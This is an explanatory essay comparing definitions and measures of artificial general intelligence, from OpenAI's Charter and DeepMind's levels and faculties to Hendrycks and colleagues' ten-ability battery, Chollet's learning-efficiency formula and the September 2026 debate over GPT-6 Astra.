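The best-known definition of this kind comes from OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which uses the term AGI for "highly autonomous systems" that can "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In the Charter, OpenAI promises to use any influence it gains over AGI for the benefit of all, and to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger for the second promise would be the rival having "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". A definition based on work suits these promises because a system that could do most jobs would change society regardless of how it learned to do them.

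Morris and colleagues like the Charter definition's focus on performance and think economic value could serve as a measure. But they note that some abilities, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, have no clear price, even if they sometimes help people write successful books or run companies. They also object that a system produces economic value only when somebody uses it, so a law against AI in courtrooms might stop a machine from counting as AGI even if it could do a lawyer's work. This reading is slightly uncharitable, because the Charter requires the systems to outperform people and does not mention anyone employing them.

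The wording doesn't specify whether a system has to beat average workers or the best ones, or whether "most" work means most jobs, most hours or most wages. The work that counts as valuable also changes over time. In 1800 most people farmed, and a machine that outperformed them at everything they did would be of little use in a modern office. A system could therefore meet the definition in one decade and fail it in the next, unless it learned the new jobs or its developer trained it for them.

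### The Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues wanted a scale with several levels rather than a single threshold, like the standard levels of driving automation. Their grid has one column for narrow systems and one for general ones, and they rate performance in both by comparing it with people's.

| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples in September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
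| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Imagen | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

The percentiles compare a system with adults who have the skill in question, so its written English is measured against that of fluent, literate people. A general system reaches a level when it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues think that "Competent AGI" fits most earlier ideas of AGI and that OpenAI's definition belongs two levels higher, at "Exceptional". Two people who disagree about whether AGI exists may therefore only disagree about which level counts as AGI.

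Morris and colleagues judge a system by its capabilities, not its processes, so it does not have to think as people do or be conscious to count as AGI. They judge what it could do, whether or not anyone puts it to use. They grade autonomy separately, on a scale from a tool that a person fully controls to an agent that works alone, because people may choose to control even a very capable system closely. OpenAI's definition, by contrast, requires high autonomy.

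These rules are harder to apply when what a system can do depends on the user's skill. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it drew better than most people. They added that in practice it might be only Competent, because most users could not write the prompts needed to get its best work.

Morris and colleagues include learning among the tasks of a general system, along with knowing when to ask for help and understanding what people think. They call the ability to learn new skills "essential to generality" because developers cannot prepare a system for every possible use. Chollet uses the same argument to emphasize learning over existing skill. Morris and colleagues can accept the argument and still define generality by what a system can do, because they regard learning as one more thing it can do. A tester can teach the system an unfamiliar card game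 and see how well it plays, without knowing how it works inside.

This is a sensible way to combine the two views, but much depends on how heavily learning counts. If learning is one task among many, and a general system only has to succeed at most of them, a system that can't learn at all could still qualify. Morris and colleagues call learning a prerequisite in one place, but elsewhere they leave open whether a system must pass any particular task, such as learning.

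*Levels of AGI* proposes a grid of levels but no test to go with it. It recommends a "living benchmark" to which people keep adding tasks, and suggests that the pass mark would be very high but probably below 100%, since no person can do everything either. To show that a system has not reached a level, a critic only needs to find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses how well various definitions could settle a claim that AGI has arrived, finds that the scheme has no fixed procedure for revising the levels or the choice of benchmarks. The levels and the choice of benchmarks also remain tied to Google DeepMind, which builds the kind of system they would be used to judge.

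The grid also has only two columns for breadth, so a nearly general system falls in the same column as a chess program. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* proposes finer grades, including one for agents that succeed in domains requiring different abilities, such as language, logic and creative work.

### Claims that AGI already exists

In a 2023 essay, Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued that AGI had already arrived. As Morris and colleagues summarise the argument, generality is the key property of AGI, and the language models of the time could discuss many topics, carry out many tasks, work in several languages, and "learn" from a few examples or none. Morris and colleagues agreed that the models were broad, but replied that a model is not yet good enough if the code it writes is not reliably correct. They put these models at the Emerging level.

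Agüera y Arcas still held this view in September 2026, when he told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language". He suggests that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. This isn't true of people, who can lose their language through brain damage and still do mathematics, play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas thinks language models differ because their linguistic and reasoning abilities are not cleanly separate.

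He and Norvig were impressed that the models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do, so his case rests partly on how the models acquired their abilities, not only on how many they have. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, disputes the claim by also looking at how a system learns. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person, would have read far less, and would learn much better. Goertzel objected that OpenAI's Astra only did faster what he could do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. The first objection is a weak argument against generality, because most people also can't do anything that Goertzel couldn't learn to do.

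Chen, Belkin and colleagues give a longer defence in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Nature, February 2026). They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They argue that language models meet it, and that critics demand more of machines than of people. No person is free of errors or has mastered every subject, and nobody expects an intelligent alien to have a human brain.

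Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers, as Johnson reports for the University of California. The lowest consists of basic literacy and ordinary conversation. Researchers at UC San Diego found in 2025 that judges in a Turing test took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The next tier includes winning gold medals at academic olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several subjects. The highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people ever make. Chen and colleagues conclude that the best language models have reached the first two tiers, and that this is more than we ask of a person before saying they have general intelligence.

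One objection to these definitions is that children learn from far fewer examples than language models do. A reader commenting on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, quotes the reply that a chess master who needed ten years to reach a certain level is just as good a player as one who reached it in a year. This is true, and it is a pure example of the repertoire view, but it works because it compares the two players only at chess. Most people would expect the quicker learner to do better at something new, as with Sutskever's two students.

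In the same comments, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that nobody would call a look-up table like Block's intelligent, however good its answers, so intelligence can't be a matter of output alone. Chen and colleagues point out that we judge other people's intelligence by their behaviour, without looking inside their heads. Maudlin replies that we also know those people have human brains. We can recognise fruit at a glance in a grocer's shop, but we couldn't if we knew that skilled craftsmen were making imitations.

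Legg and Hutter had already accepted the look-up table as intelligent, and someone interested only in effects can do the same. If the table answered every question, it would replace as many workers as a mind would. Maudlin's point matters more when we have seen only some of the answers, because knowing how the system works helps us guess how it will do on the rest.

In the Nature article, Chen and colleagues call it an anthropocentric bias to require a body for general intelligence, and mention Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Another commenter, Daniel Story, replies that they defined general intelligence by human tasks, some of which involve moving. They could answer that the words "almost all" in their definition allow exceptions, but they would then need to explain which exceptions matter. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, objects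 that they move from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two were the same.

### Ten abilities worth ten points each

Another approach replaces this kind of argument with a list of abilities to test. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It adapts its list of ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over more than a century by analysing which mental test results correlate. Most major IQ tests now follow this theory. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and a system that scores 100% counts as an AGI.

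| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

*General knowledge* has five parts worth two points each: common sense, science, social science, history and culture. A tester might ask what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete, or what the Congress of Vienna was trying to achieve. It makes no difference how the system came to know the answer. Mathematics and the combined reading and writing ability also consist largely of things people learn at school. GPT-5 got 29 of the 30 points for these three abilities, just over half its total.

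*On-the-spot reasoning* covers new problems that a system can't solve from habit alone. Induction, or working out a rule from examples, is worth four points. Deduction and understanding other people's minds are worth two each. In one question about minds, a shopper carries a closed can of mouldy crisps to the till, and the system has to say whether the shopper is likely to know about the mould. Planning is worth one point. The last point is for adaptation. Testers can check this with a psychological test in which people sort cards and have to infer the rule after hearing only whether each choice was right. GPT-5 lost that point and two of the four for induction.

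*Long-term memory storage* is the ability to keep learning from recent experience. It is worth ten points, and neither model scored any. Four points are for linking pieces of information, such as a name with a face or a format with a type of document. Three are for remembering the gist of stories and events, and three for exact recall. Typical tasks are summarising the ending of a novel the user shared yesterday, or laying out a balance sheet by a standard agreed earlier in the week.

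The battery therefore includes continual learning, but a system can fail it completely and lose only ten points. Learning within a session counts elsewhere, mainly under reasoning and working memory. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that developers use a model's strengths to hide its weaknesses. For example, they put a whole project into the model's input because it can't remember the project from one day to the next. This becomes expensive and stops working when a task builds up weeks of material. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) expected ordinary engineering to fix every gap except memory storage, which they thought needed a breakthrough. Khoja, who co-wrote the definition, estimated a 50% chance that a publicly released model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

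Some of the scores are hard to interpret because a weakness in one ability, such as vision, can lower a model's score for another, such as reasoning. Khoja and Hiscott report that the leading models did worse than most people on Raven's matrices, the pattern puzzles, when given the pictures. When given a written description of the same puzzles, the models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people.

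The battery is a list of tasks, not a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a system by hand, but two graders may disagree. Hendrycks and colleagues' website gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, which are now old models. Those scores don't indicate what the leading systems of late 2026 can do.

### How an average can hide a zero

Suppose an office is choosing between two AI assistants. One scores 100% on nine of the abilities and 0% on memory storage. The other scores 90% on every ability.

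| Assistant | Each of nine abilities | Memory storage | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brilliant but forgetful | 100 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Good all round | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The assistants have the same average score, but they would be very different to work with. Even after a year, somebody would have to tell the forgetful one every morning who the clients are, how the office files its invoices and what went wrong the day before. A *profile*, which lists the ten scores separately, shows the problem. Hendrycks and colleagues describe almost exactly this case, a system with a total of 90% and a form of "amnesia", and recommend publishing the profile along with the total.

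Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, prefers to change the way of averaging. For ten scores, the general formula is:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

When *p* is 1, M(p) is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores reduce the result more. At 0 it becomes the geometric mean, the tenth root of the scores' product, and at −1 it becomes the harmonic mean, which low scores reduce even further. Fourati averages M(p) over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. By this measure the all-round assistant still scores 90%, while the forgetful one falls to about 38%. GPT-4 drops from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 drops from 58%, the figure in the first version of Hendrycks and colleagues' paper, to 24%.

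Fourati is right that strength in one ability often can't make up for the absence of another, but the exact numbers are less reliable. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero whatever the other scores were, so Fourati replaces zeros with a millionth of full marks. If he had used a hundredth, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 39% rather than 16%. Fourati supports the measure by noting that GPT-5's score of 24% is close to its results on a hard reasoning benchmark, which are between about 10% and 18%. But percentages on two unrelated scales can be similar by coincidence. The profile doesn't require any of these choices, though it also gives no single answer to whether a system is an AGI.

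### DeepMind's ten faculties

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published a framework by Burnell and colleagues that gives its result as a profile. The framework also has ten headings, but not the same ten. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

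Burnell and colleagues treat learning as a faculty separate from memory. It covers acquiring knowledge and skills through experience, study or instruction, which is broader than the storage that Hendrycks and colleagues test. Burnell and colleagues do not count speed as a faculty, because it depends partly on hardware and networks, but they want testers to record it. As in "Levels of AGI", which some of them helped to write, they consider what a system accomplishes, not how.

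Their protocol has three stages. Testers first give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. Each task should isolate one ability where possible, and the set should vary in format and include some tasks that are easy for people but hard for machines. An independent body should check both the tasks and the results.

The testers then give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions and access to tools. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Hendrycks and colleagues instead use an idealized well-educated adult as their standard. A person with full marks on their battery would have mastered all ten abilities, which is far more than a degree requires.

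In the last stage, the testers calculate the percentage of the people that the system outperforms at each faculty. A system above the median in all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations. A system could be in the 99th percentile for reasoning but only the 5th for learning, and Burnell and colleagues expect any such weakness to prevent it from doing some things that most people can do. They do not combine the results into a total score, so the forgetful assistant's strengths could not offset its poor memory.

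They illustrated this with imaginary systems because the tests did not exist yet. They found large gaps in the available benchmarks for metacognition, attention, social cognition and learning. The gap in learning benchmarks makes it harder to distinguish learning from knowing. DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests in five neglected areas, according to *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu about why people still hesitate to call GPT-6 an AGI.

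Burnell and colleagues also want the tasks to be held out, meaning that neither the system nor its developers have seen them. If a system has seen the answers before, they argue, its results probably don't reflect general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly advise testers to reword questions, in case a company has trained its model on something very like the test. Both groups set out to judge only what a system can do, but they also have to consider where its answers came from, because a system that has prepared for the tasks in a test may lack the other abilities they want to measure.

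### September 2026

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, provided a real case for applying these definitions. Two executives said they believed AGI had arrived, but neither named a definition or a test. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed journalists to the AGI era and said in an interview, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted, "AGI has arrived."

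The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered Huang within hours. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, a blog post from the research consultancy Forrester, quotes Marcus's complaint that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". OpenAI's leaders also disagreed with one another. Huxiu reports that about a week before the release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the company was not quite at AGI but that by the end of the year it would have an internal system he would call AGI. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, thought it was 80% of the way there.

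The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (September 10, 2026) compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers had proposed. The society, which represents AGI researchers, noted that no test for AGI is generally accepted. It listed strong results, including 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and either 62.7% or 99.9% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness. Astra scored lower on other tests, such as AutomationBench (41.4%) and Terminal-Bench 4.0 (57.9%). For a few older proposals, including Turing's imitation game, the society had evidence only from earlier GPT models.

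The society also raised the question of which system had done what. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI published a proof that addresses the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra then helped formalise and verify it. The proof shows how far OpenAI's research has come, but finding it is not among the things Astra can do.

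The comparison included ten tasks that Marcus had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. Marcus referred to them in his reply to Huang, and he and Brundage would accept success at eight of the ten as strong evidence of generality. Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because Marcus had also helped write Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, and several of the ten tasks look more like tests of superintelligence. The criticism is fair to the extent that a well-educated adult might fail those tasks. But Huang could not have relied on Hendrycks and colleagues' definition either, because they had published no score for Astra.

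Most of the definitions lacked the measurements needed to judge whether Astra qualified. Agüera y Arcas and Chen and colleagues already counted earlier models as AGI, so their conclusions didn't depend on Astra. On Morris and colleagues' grid, Astra was at least Emerging and quite possibly Competent, but nobody had built the benchmark needed to decide between the two. DeepMind's faculties still lacked tests. OpenAI's definition would require a comparison with workers across the whole economy, and a benchmark score of 41.4% can't provide one unless we know how people do on the same tasks.

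The evidence about real work was mixed. Huxiu describes how Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor with early access, got Astra to build a virtual Library of Alexandria that visitors can walk around, with scrolls they can read and several historical theories of its decline. That takes programming, historical research, design and storytelling, which usually require different people. Mollick also found that Astra could keep working on one job for days. But according to the same article, the amount of work Astra could do alone fell from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rose from 50% to 80%. The article also describes a small shop in San Francisco run entirely by an AI, which fell behind with the rent, approved staff leave with little scrutiny, and lost $62,000 in four months. An employer who needs the job done properly nine times in ten will care about these failures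 as much as about the range of things a system can do at its best.

### The AGI clause in the Microsoft contract

For several years, a great deal of money depended on what counted as AGI. Huxiu recounts that when Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI insisted on a clause to protect its mission. If OpenAI's board declared that the company had achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its rights to any later technology. The contract did not clearly define AGI, and the clause gave OpenAI a reason to declare it early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it.

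In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft added a financial trigger that would end Microsoft's exclusive rights once OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profit. An accountant could check this condition, but Hendrycks and colleagues object that profit is a poor sign of general intelligence, since the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. A company could also build an AGI and lose money on it.

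On October 28, 2025, the companies updated the agreement so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft also gained rights to OpenAI's models through 2032, including models built after AGI. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* raised the question of how the panel would decide, but the panel never had to. Huxiu reports that in April 2026 the companies replaced the AGI triggers with dates. Microsoft's licence now runs until 2032 and its share of revenue until 2030, whether or not OpenAI declares AGI.

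OpenAI was emphasizing the term less elsewhere too. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) describes new principles from Altman that focus less on a future AGI and more on the present than the Charter does. When a journalist asked Brockman in September whether he was officially declaring AGI, he replied that the word was no longer tied to the agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a spiritual concept. His announcement did not affect Microsoft's rights.

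## Measuring how efficiently a system learns

"On the Measure of Intelligence", a 2019 paper by François Chollet, proposed a measure of learning that accounts for what a system already knows. Chollet observed that developers can make a program skilled at any fixed task, such as a particular board game, by writing expert knowledge into it or having it practise far more than any person could. The program's skill then reflects how much knowledge or practice it received, and we learn little about how it would handle a game nobody had prepared it for.

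With enough examples, even a crude method will work. Suppose a game-playing program stores positions with the best move for each, and in a new position copies the move from the most similar stored one. It will play badly with a hundred examples, but with enough billions of them, nearly every new position will closely resemble a stored one, and the program will play well using the same method.

Chollet concluded that skill alone is not evidence of intelligence, and he criticised AI researchers for still comparing machines with people at board and video games. He wanted to measure how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of knowledge and experience.

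### Tasks that are new to the developers too

Testing a system on new questions solves only part of this problem. Suppose a tutor reads an exam paper in advance and drills a pupil in a method for every question. The pupil has never seen the questions, but his marks mostly reflect the tutor's preparation. Chollet therefore distinguishes tasks that are new only to the system from tasks that are also new to its developers. If the developers foresaw a task, they may have done the adapting themselves. Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to put his ideas into practice, and ARC Prize, the organisation behind them, likewise expects an AGI to adapt to problems that its developers "did not anticipate".

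This kind of novelty is a matter of degree. A chess program soon reaches positions nobody has seen, but its programmers knew it would be playing chess. A change to the rules, like the one Legg and Hutter imagined for Deep Blue, would probably be new to the programmers too, and a request to plan a bus timetable almost certainly would be.

### The formula

Chollet defines the intelligence of a system as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and how difficult the tasks are to generalise to. In slightly simplified notation, his formula is:

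Intelligence = average over tasks of [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | The level of skill that the task requires |
| ω | The importance that the tester gives to the task |
| C | A course of training that brings the system to the required level |
| p(C) | The probability of that course of training |
| GD | Generalisation difficulty |
| P | Prior knowledge |
| E | Experience |

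Chollet measures the last three terms by the length of programs, much as Legg and Hutter measure the complexity of environments. Suppose the shortest program that does a task well enough is 1,000 bits long.

Prior knowledge, P, is the share of this program that the system contains before training. If the program is 1,000 bits long and someone with the untrained system would need only 900 more bits to write it, P is 0.1.

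Experience (E) is the share that the training data supply. It includes only information that is relevant to the task and new to the system at the time, so information the system has already learned adds nothing. But if the system receives information and fails to retain it, that information counts again the next time, so E can be greater than 1.

Generalisation difficulty (GD) measures how far the test differs from the preparation. It is the share of the program still missing for someone who has the untrained system and the simplest program that does as well as possible on the training examples. If the test only repeats those examples, GD and the score are both 0, because the system could pass by memorising.

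The tester divides GD by P + E for each course of training, then averages the results, weighting each course by its probability. A task adds nothing to the total if the system never reaches the required level, however little experience it uses.

### Four systems with the same skill

For one task and one course of training, with the weight and required skill both set to 1, the formula reduces to GD / (P + E). The four systems below all reach the same skill level.

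| System | Generalisation difficulty | Prior knowledge | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Slow learner | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| Mostly built in | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.05 | about 0.05 |
| Stored table of answers | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An examiner who looked only at the results could not tell these systems apart. The slow learner scores a tenth as much as the quick one because it needed much of the same information repeatedly. The mostly built-in system needed very little experience, but its developers had already supplied 90% of the solution. The stored table's developers supplied the whole solution, leaving it nothing to learn.

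*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) gives a looser version of the ratio, dividing how quickly a system acquires skills by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure it needs. This version is easier to picture, but it leaves out how much each test differs from the training.

### Comparison with universal intelligence

By contrast, the stored table got the highest score under Legg and Hutter's formula in the earlier example with two buttons. That formula ignores how an agent acquired its abilities.

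| | Universal intelligence | Chollet's measure |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | All computable environments, with more weight on simple ones | A scope that the tester chooses |
| Prior knowledge | No penalty | Lowers the score |
| Experience | Costs only the rewards missed while learning | Lowers the score directly |
| Computing | Left out | Left out |
| Stored table of answers | Can score very highly | Scores zero |

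Chollet mentioned that a measure of efficiency could also include computing, time, energy and risk, but his formula covers only information. Like Legg and Hutter's, it doesn't penalize slow computation.

Both formulas depend on choices that mathematics doesn't determine. Legg and Hutter have to choose a reference machine, while Chollet has to choose the tasks, their weights, and a programming language in which to measure the programs. Chollet's choice of tasks is at least easier for others to see and dispute.

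Which measure is more useful depends on what the user wants to know. A warehouse owner has no reason to mark down a machine for already knowing about warehouses. But if the owner plans to turn the building into a hospital, it would help to know how much the machine can learn from a few weeks on the wards.

### From a scale to a definition of AGI

Chollet's formula provides a scale but no threshold for AGI. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* sets the threshold at human level, defining AGI as the ability to acquire "any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Of the two imaginary machines described earlier, only the one like a bright child could meet this definition, because the other's repertoire, though vast, is fixed.

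Taken literally, the word "any" would exclude a machine that learned everything except wine tasting faster than people do. The definition also doesn't specify which human to compare the machine with, and some people need ten driving lessons while others need a hundred.

In practice, Chollet has used a simpler rule. He wrote in December 2024 that we will know AGI has arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) recalled this rule and used it to judge that AGI had not arrived as of January 2026.

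The rule can be applied without measuring prior knowledge. But a model that learned inefficiently could still pass if it knew so much that few tasks were new to it. The rule and the definition could therefore give different results for the same machine. The rule also depends on how inventive the test designers are, because a suitable task may exist even if they can't think of one.

### Measuring prior knowledge and experience

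Nobody can calculate Chollet's formula exactly, because it involves shortest programs, as Legg and Hutter's does. Even a rough estimate is difficult for a model trained on much of the internet, since outsiders rarely know what was in the data. It is also unclear whether that training counts as experience or as prior knowledge. The classification matters because P, the term for prior knowledge, cannot exceed 1 however extensive the training, while E, the term for experience, can.

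Chollet and his colleagues found an example of the problem in their own tests. The early ARC-AGI puzzles consist of coloured grids, which the testers send to language models as grids of numbers. The instructions don't mention ARC-AGI or explain which colour each number represents. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think nevertheless wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which is correct for these puzzles. Chollet and his colleagues concluded that the model's training data probably included a good deal of ARC-AGI material. They could not determine whether this was deliberate or how much it had helped.

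The test puzzles were secret, so the model need not have memorised any answers. But if secret puzzles closely resemble published ones, a model can learn the general type in advance. Keeping the test puzzles secret then ensures that the exact puzzles are new, but they may not differ from the published ones in any important way.

Chollet controls prior knowledge where he can't measure it. The ARC-AGI puzzles require only what he calls core knowledge, such as the idea of an object, simple arithmetic with whole numbers, and basic facts about shapes and their connections. Children usually have this knowledge by age four. If all test-takers have it, the tester can compare how much experience each one needs. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the latest test, which makes this comparison by counting actions.

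This is sensible, but it controls only the knowledge that a puzzle requires. A model trained on thousands of similar puzzles has additional knowledge, and may recognise a trick that a person has to discover. Counting actions in effect removes P from the ratio. In the table of four systems, the mostly built-in one needs only an eighth as much experience as the quick learner, so it would look eight times as efficient by that count.

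### Children, memorisers and human-like priors

Joseph Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, objects that children learn better than adults in many studies, so defining intelligence as learning efficiency would mean that people become less intelligent as they grow up. Chollet's formula may not imply this, because it averages over a range of tasks and requires a certain level of skill at each. A six-year-old may learn a new language more easily than her father but make no progress with tax law. The father could score higher if the range includes many tasks like tax law. But if it includes only tasks that both can learn, the child might well score higher, and anyone who accepts the definition would have to accept that she is more intelligent.

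Chen also argues that machines can memorise hundreds of thousands of items in a short time, which would make them far more intelligent than people by this definition. This misreads Chollet's version, in which memorised answers to familiar questions have a generalisation difficulty of zero. Chen also says the definition assumes unlimited data and computing power. Chollet argues nearly the reverse, that a tester should take account of the data a system has used because more data can raise its skill.

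A better objection is that systems rarely learn at a constant rate. Suppose Anna gets 90% of her answers right after 10 hours of practice and 99% after 100, while Ben needs 20 hours to reach 90% but only 50 to reach 99%. Anna is the more efficient learner if the required level is 90%, but Ben is more efficient if it is 99%. Chollet's formula can handle both cases, but only after someone has chosen the level. Legg and Hutter had a similar problem with agents that explore for a long time before they earn much reward.

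The reliance on core knowledge also makes the measure human-centred, which Chollet accepts. In a passage that Chen quotes, he recommends measuring "a specifically human-like form of intelligence", and he describes human intelligence as highly specialised, as LeCun does. A bat might learn very quickly from echoes but fail every puzzle made of coloured squares. Given the no-free-lunch theorems, every test has to favour some assumptions over others, so human ones are reasonable for comparing machines with people.

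### Efficiency, breadth and power

*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* argues that a system that is more intelligent in Chollet's sense is also more general, because it can learn a wider range of skills. Results from real models suggest that this isn't always true.

In *Agent Plasticity*, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) measured how well AI models improve with practice at chess, at Go and Hex on small boards, and at NetHack, a dungeon-exploration game. They kept each model's weights fixed and started every game in a fresh session. Between rounds, the model studied records of its practice games and revised a set of notes, strategies and small programs for use in later sessions. The researchers then tested it on games whose records it never saw.

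They define *plasticity* as the improvement in the held-out score divided by the cost of learning:

Plasticity = (later score − starting score) / cost of learning

Cost is the dollar price of playing the practice games and revising the notes. The main comparison uses an estimate of how much each model had gained by the time it had made 90% of its total improvement, so that a model would not look worse for continuing to practise after it stopped improving.

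OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol improved at an average rate of 298 percentage points per $1,000 across the three board games, compared with 57 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. These rates are not total gains, since most of Sol's improvement cost far less than $1,000. In NetHack, however, Sol's average score fell from about 570 to 420 over 40 rounds. Claude Opus 4.8 improved substantially at Hex but got worse at Go. The models used different harnesses for NetHack, which may explain part of the difference there, but Go and Hex used the same one. How efficiently a model learns one game is therefore weak evidence of how well it will learn another, even when both are board games.

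Chollet's formula can accommodate these results because it averages over a scope of tasks. But a real test has to sample that scope, and people may be too quick to call a system general after testing it on one kind of puzzle. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* counts a definition as serious about generality if it either fixes a broad range of domains in advance or requires success in conditions for which nobody prepared the system. Chollet's definition meets the second criterion but leaves the range of domains to the tester. ARC Prize gives the narrow scope of its games as one reason for not calling Astra an AGI, even though Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3.

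The same experiment shows that an inefficient learner can still be powerful. Sol improved about five times as much per dollar as Fable 5, but Fable 5 ended with the highest scores. In the harder chess setting, Fable 5 rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, while Sol started near zero and reached 36.9%. They gained about the same amount, but Fable 5 was still the much stronger chess player at the end.

Plasticity differs somewhat from Chollet's measure. It subtracts a model's starting score but doesn't account for prior knowledge that may help the model improve, such as what it has read about chess strategy. It also depends on prices, so Singh and colleagues would rate a model as more efficient if its developer halved its price. Efficiency would still be distinct from final skill if it were measured against something other than price.

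Developers can train a model once and copy it, so learning efficiency matters most when experience is scarce or dangerous. A doctor treating the first patients with a new disease can't wait for a million cases, and a robot learning to handle explosives shouldn't need to make many mistakes. Chollet's measure is more useful for judging how a machine would perform in these situations than for predicting its overall effect on the economy.

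In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker doubts that skill-acquisition efficiency captures the whole intuitive idea of intelligence, but finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. That seems right, since when we call a surgeon brilliant, we usually mean partly that she operates well.

### Creating knowledge and using it

Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, keeps both ideas by giving them different names. He defines *intelligence* as the efficiency with which a system creates explanatory knowledge, and *competence* as its ability to use such knowledge to solve problems. Knowledge is explanatory if it accounts for what we see by describing an underlying mechanism, and lets us work out what would happen if we intervened. For example, someone who knows that cocks crow before sunrise can predict the dawn quite well, and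 if they also know that the earth turns, they can tell that waking the cock early won't make the sun rise sooner.

Thomas uses these definitions to argue that many modern AI systems have high competence but low intelligence, since they absorb explanations in training more than they create them. Natural selection, which Yudkowsky had tried to rank below humans by dividing by resources, has no intelligence by these definitions, because the knowledge it produces in the form of DNA doesn't explain anything.

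Thomas suggests several ways to measure intelligence in this sense. The *explanatory creation rate* is the total severity of the tests survived by new claims about how something works, divided by the resources used. Each test has a severity between 0 and 1. If a laboratory proposes two new mechanisms, and each survives three tests of severity 0.5, the total is 3. If the work took 100 days, the rate is 0.03 per day. Another laboratory that needed 300 days for the same result would have a rate of 0.01 per day. A second measure counts the new "what if" questions that a system can answer correctly, and a third counts the changes to its explanations that hold up under criticism.

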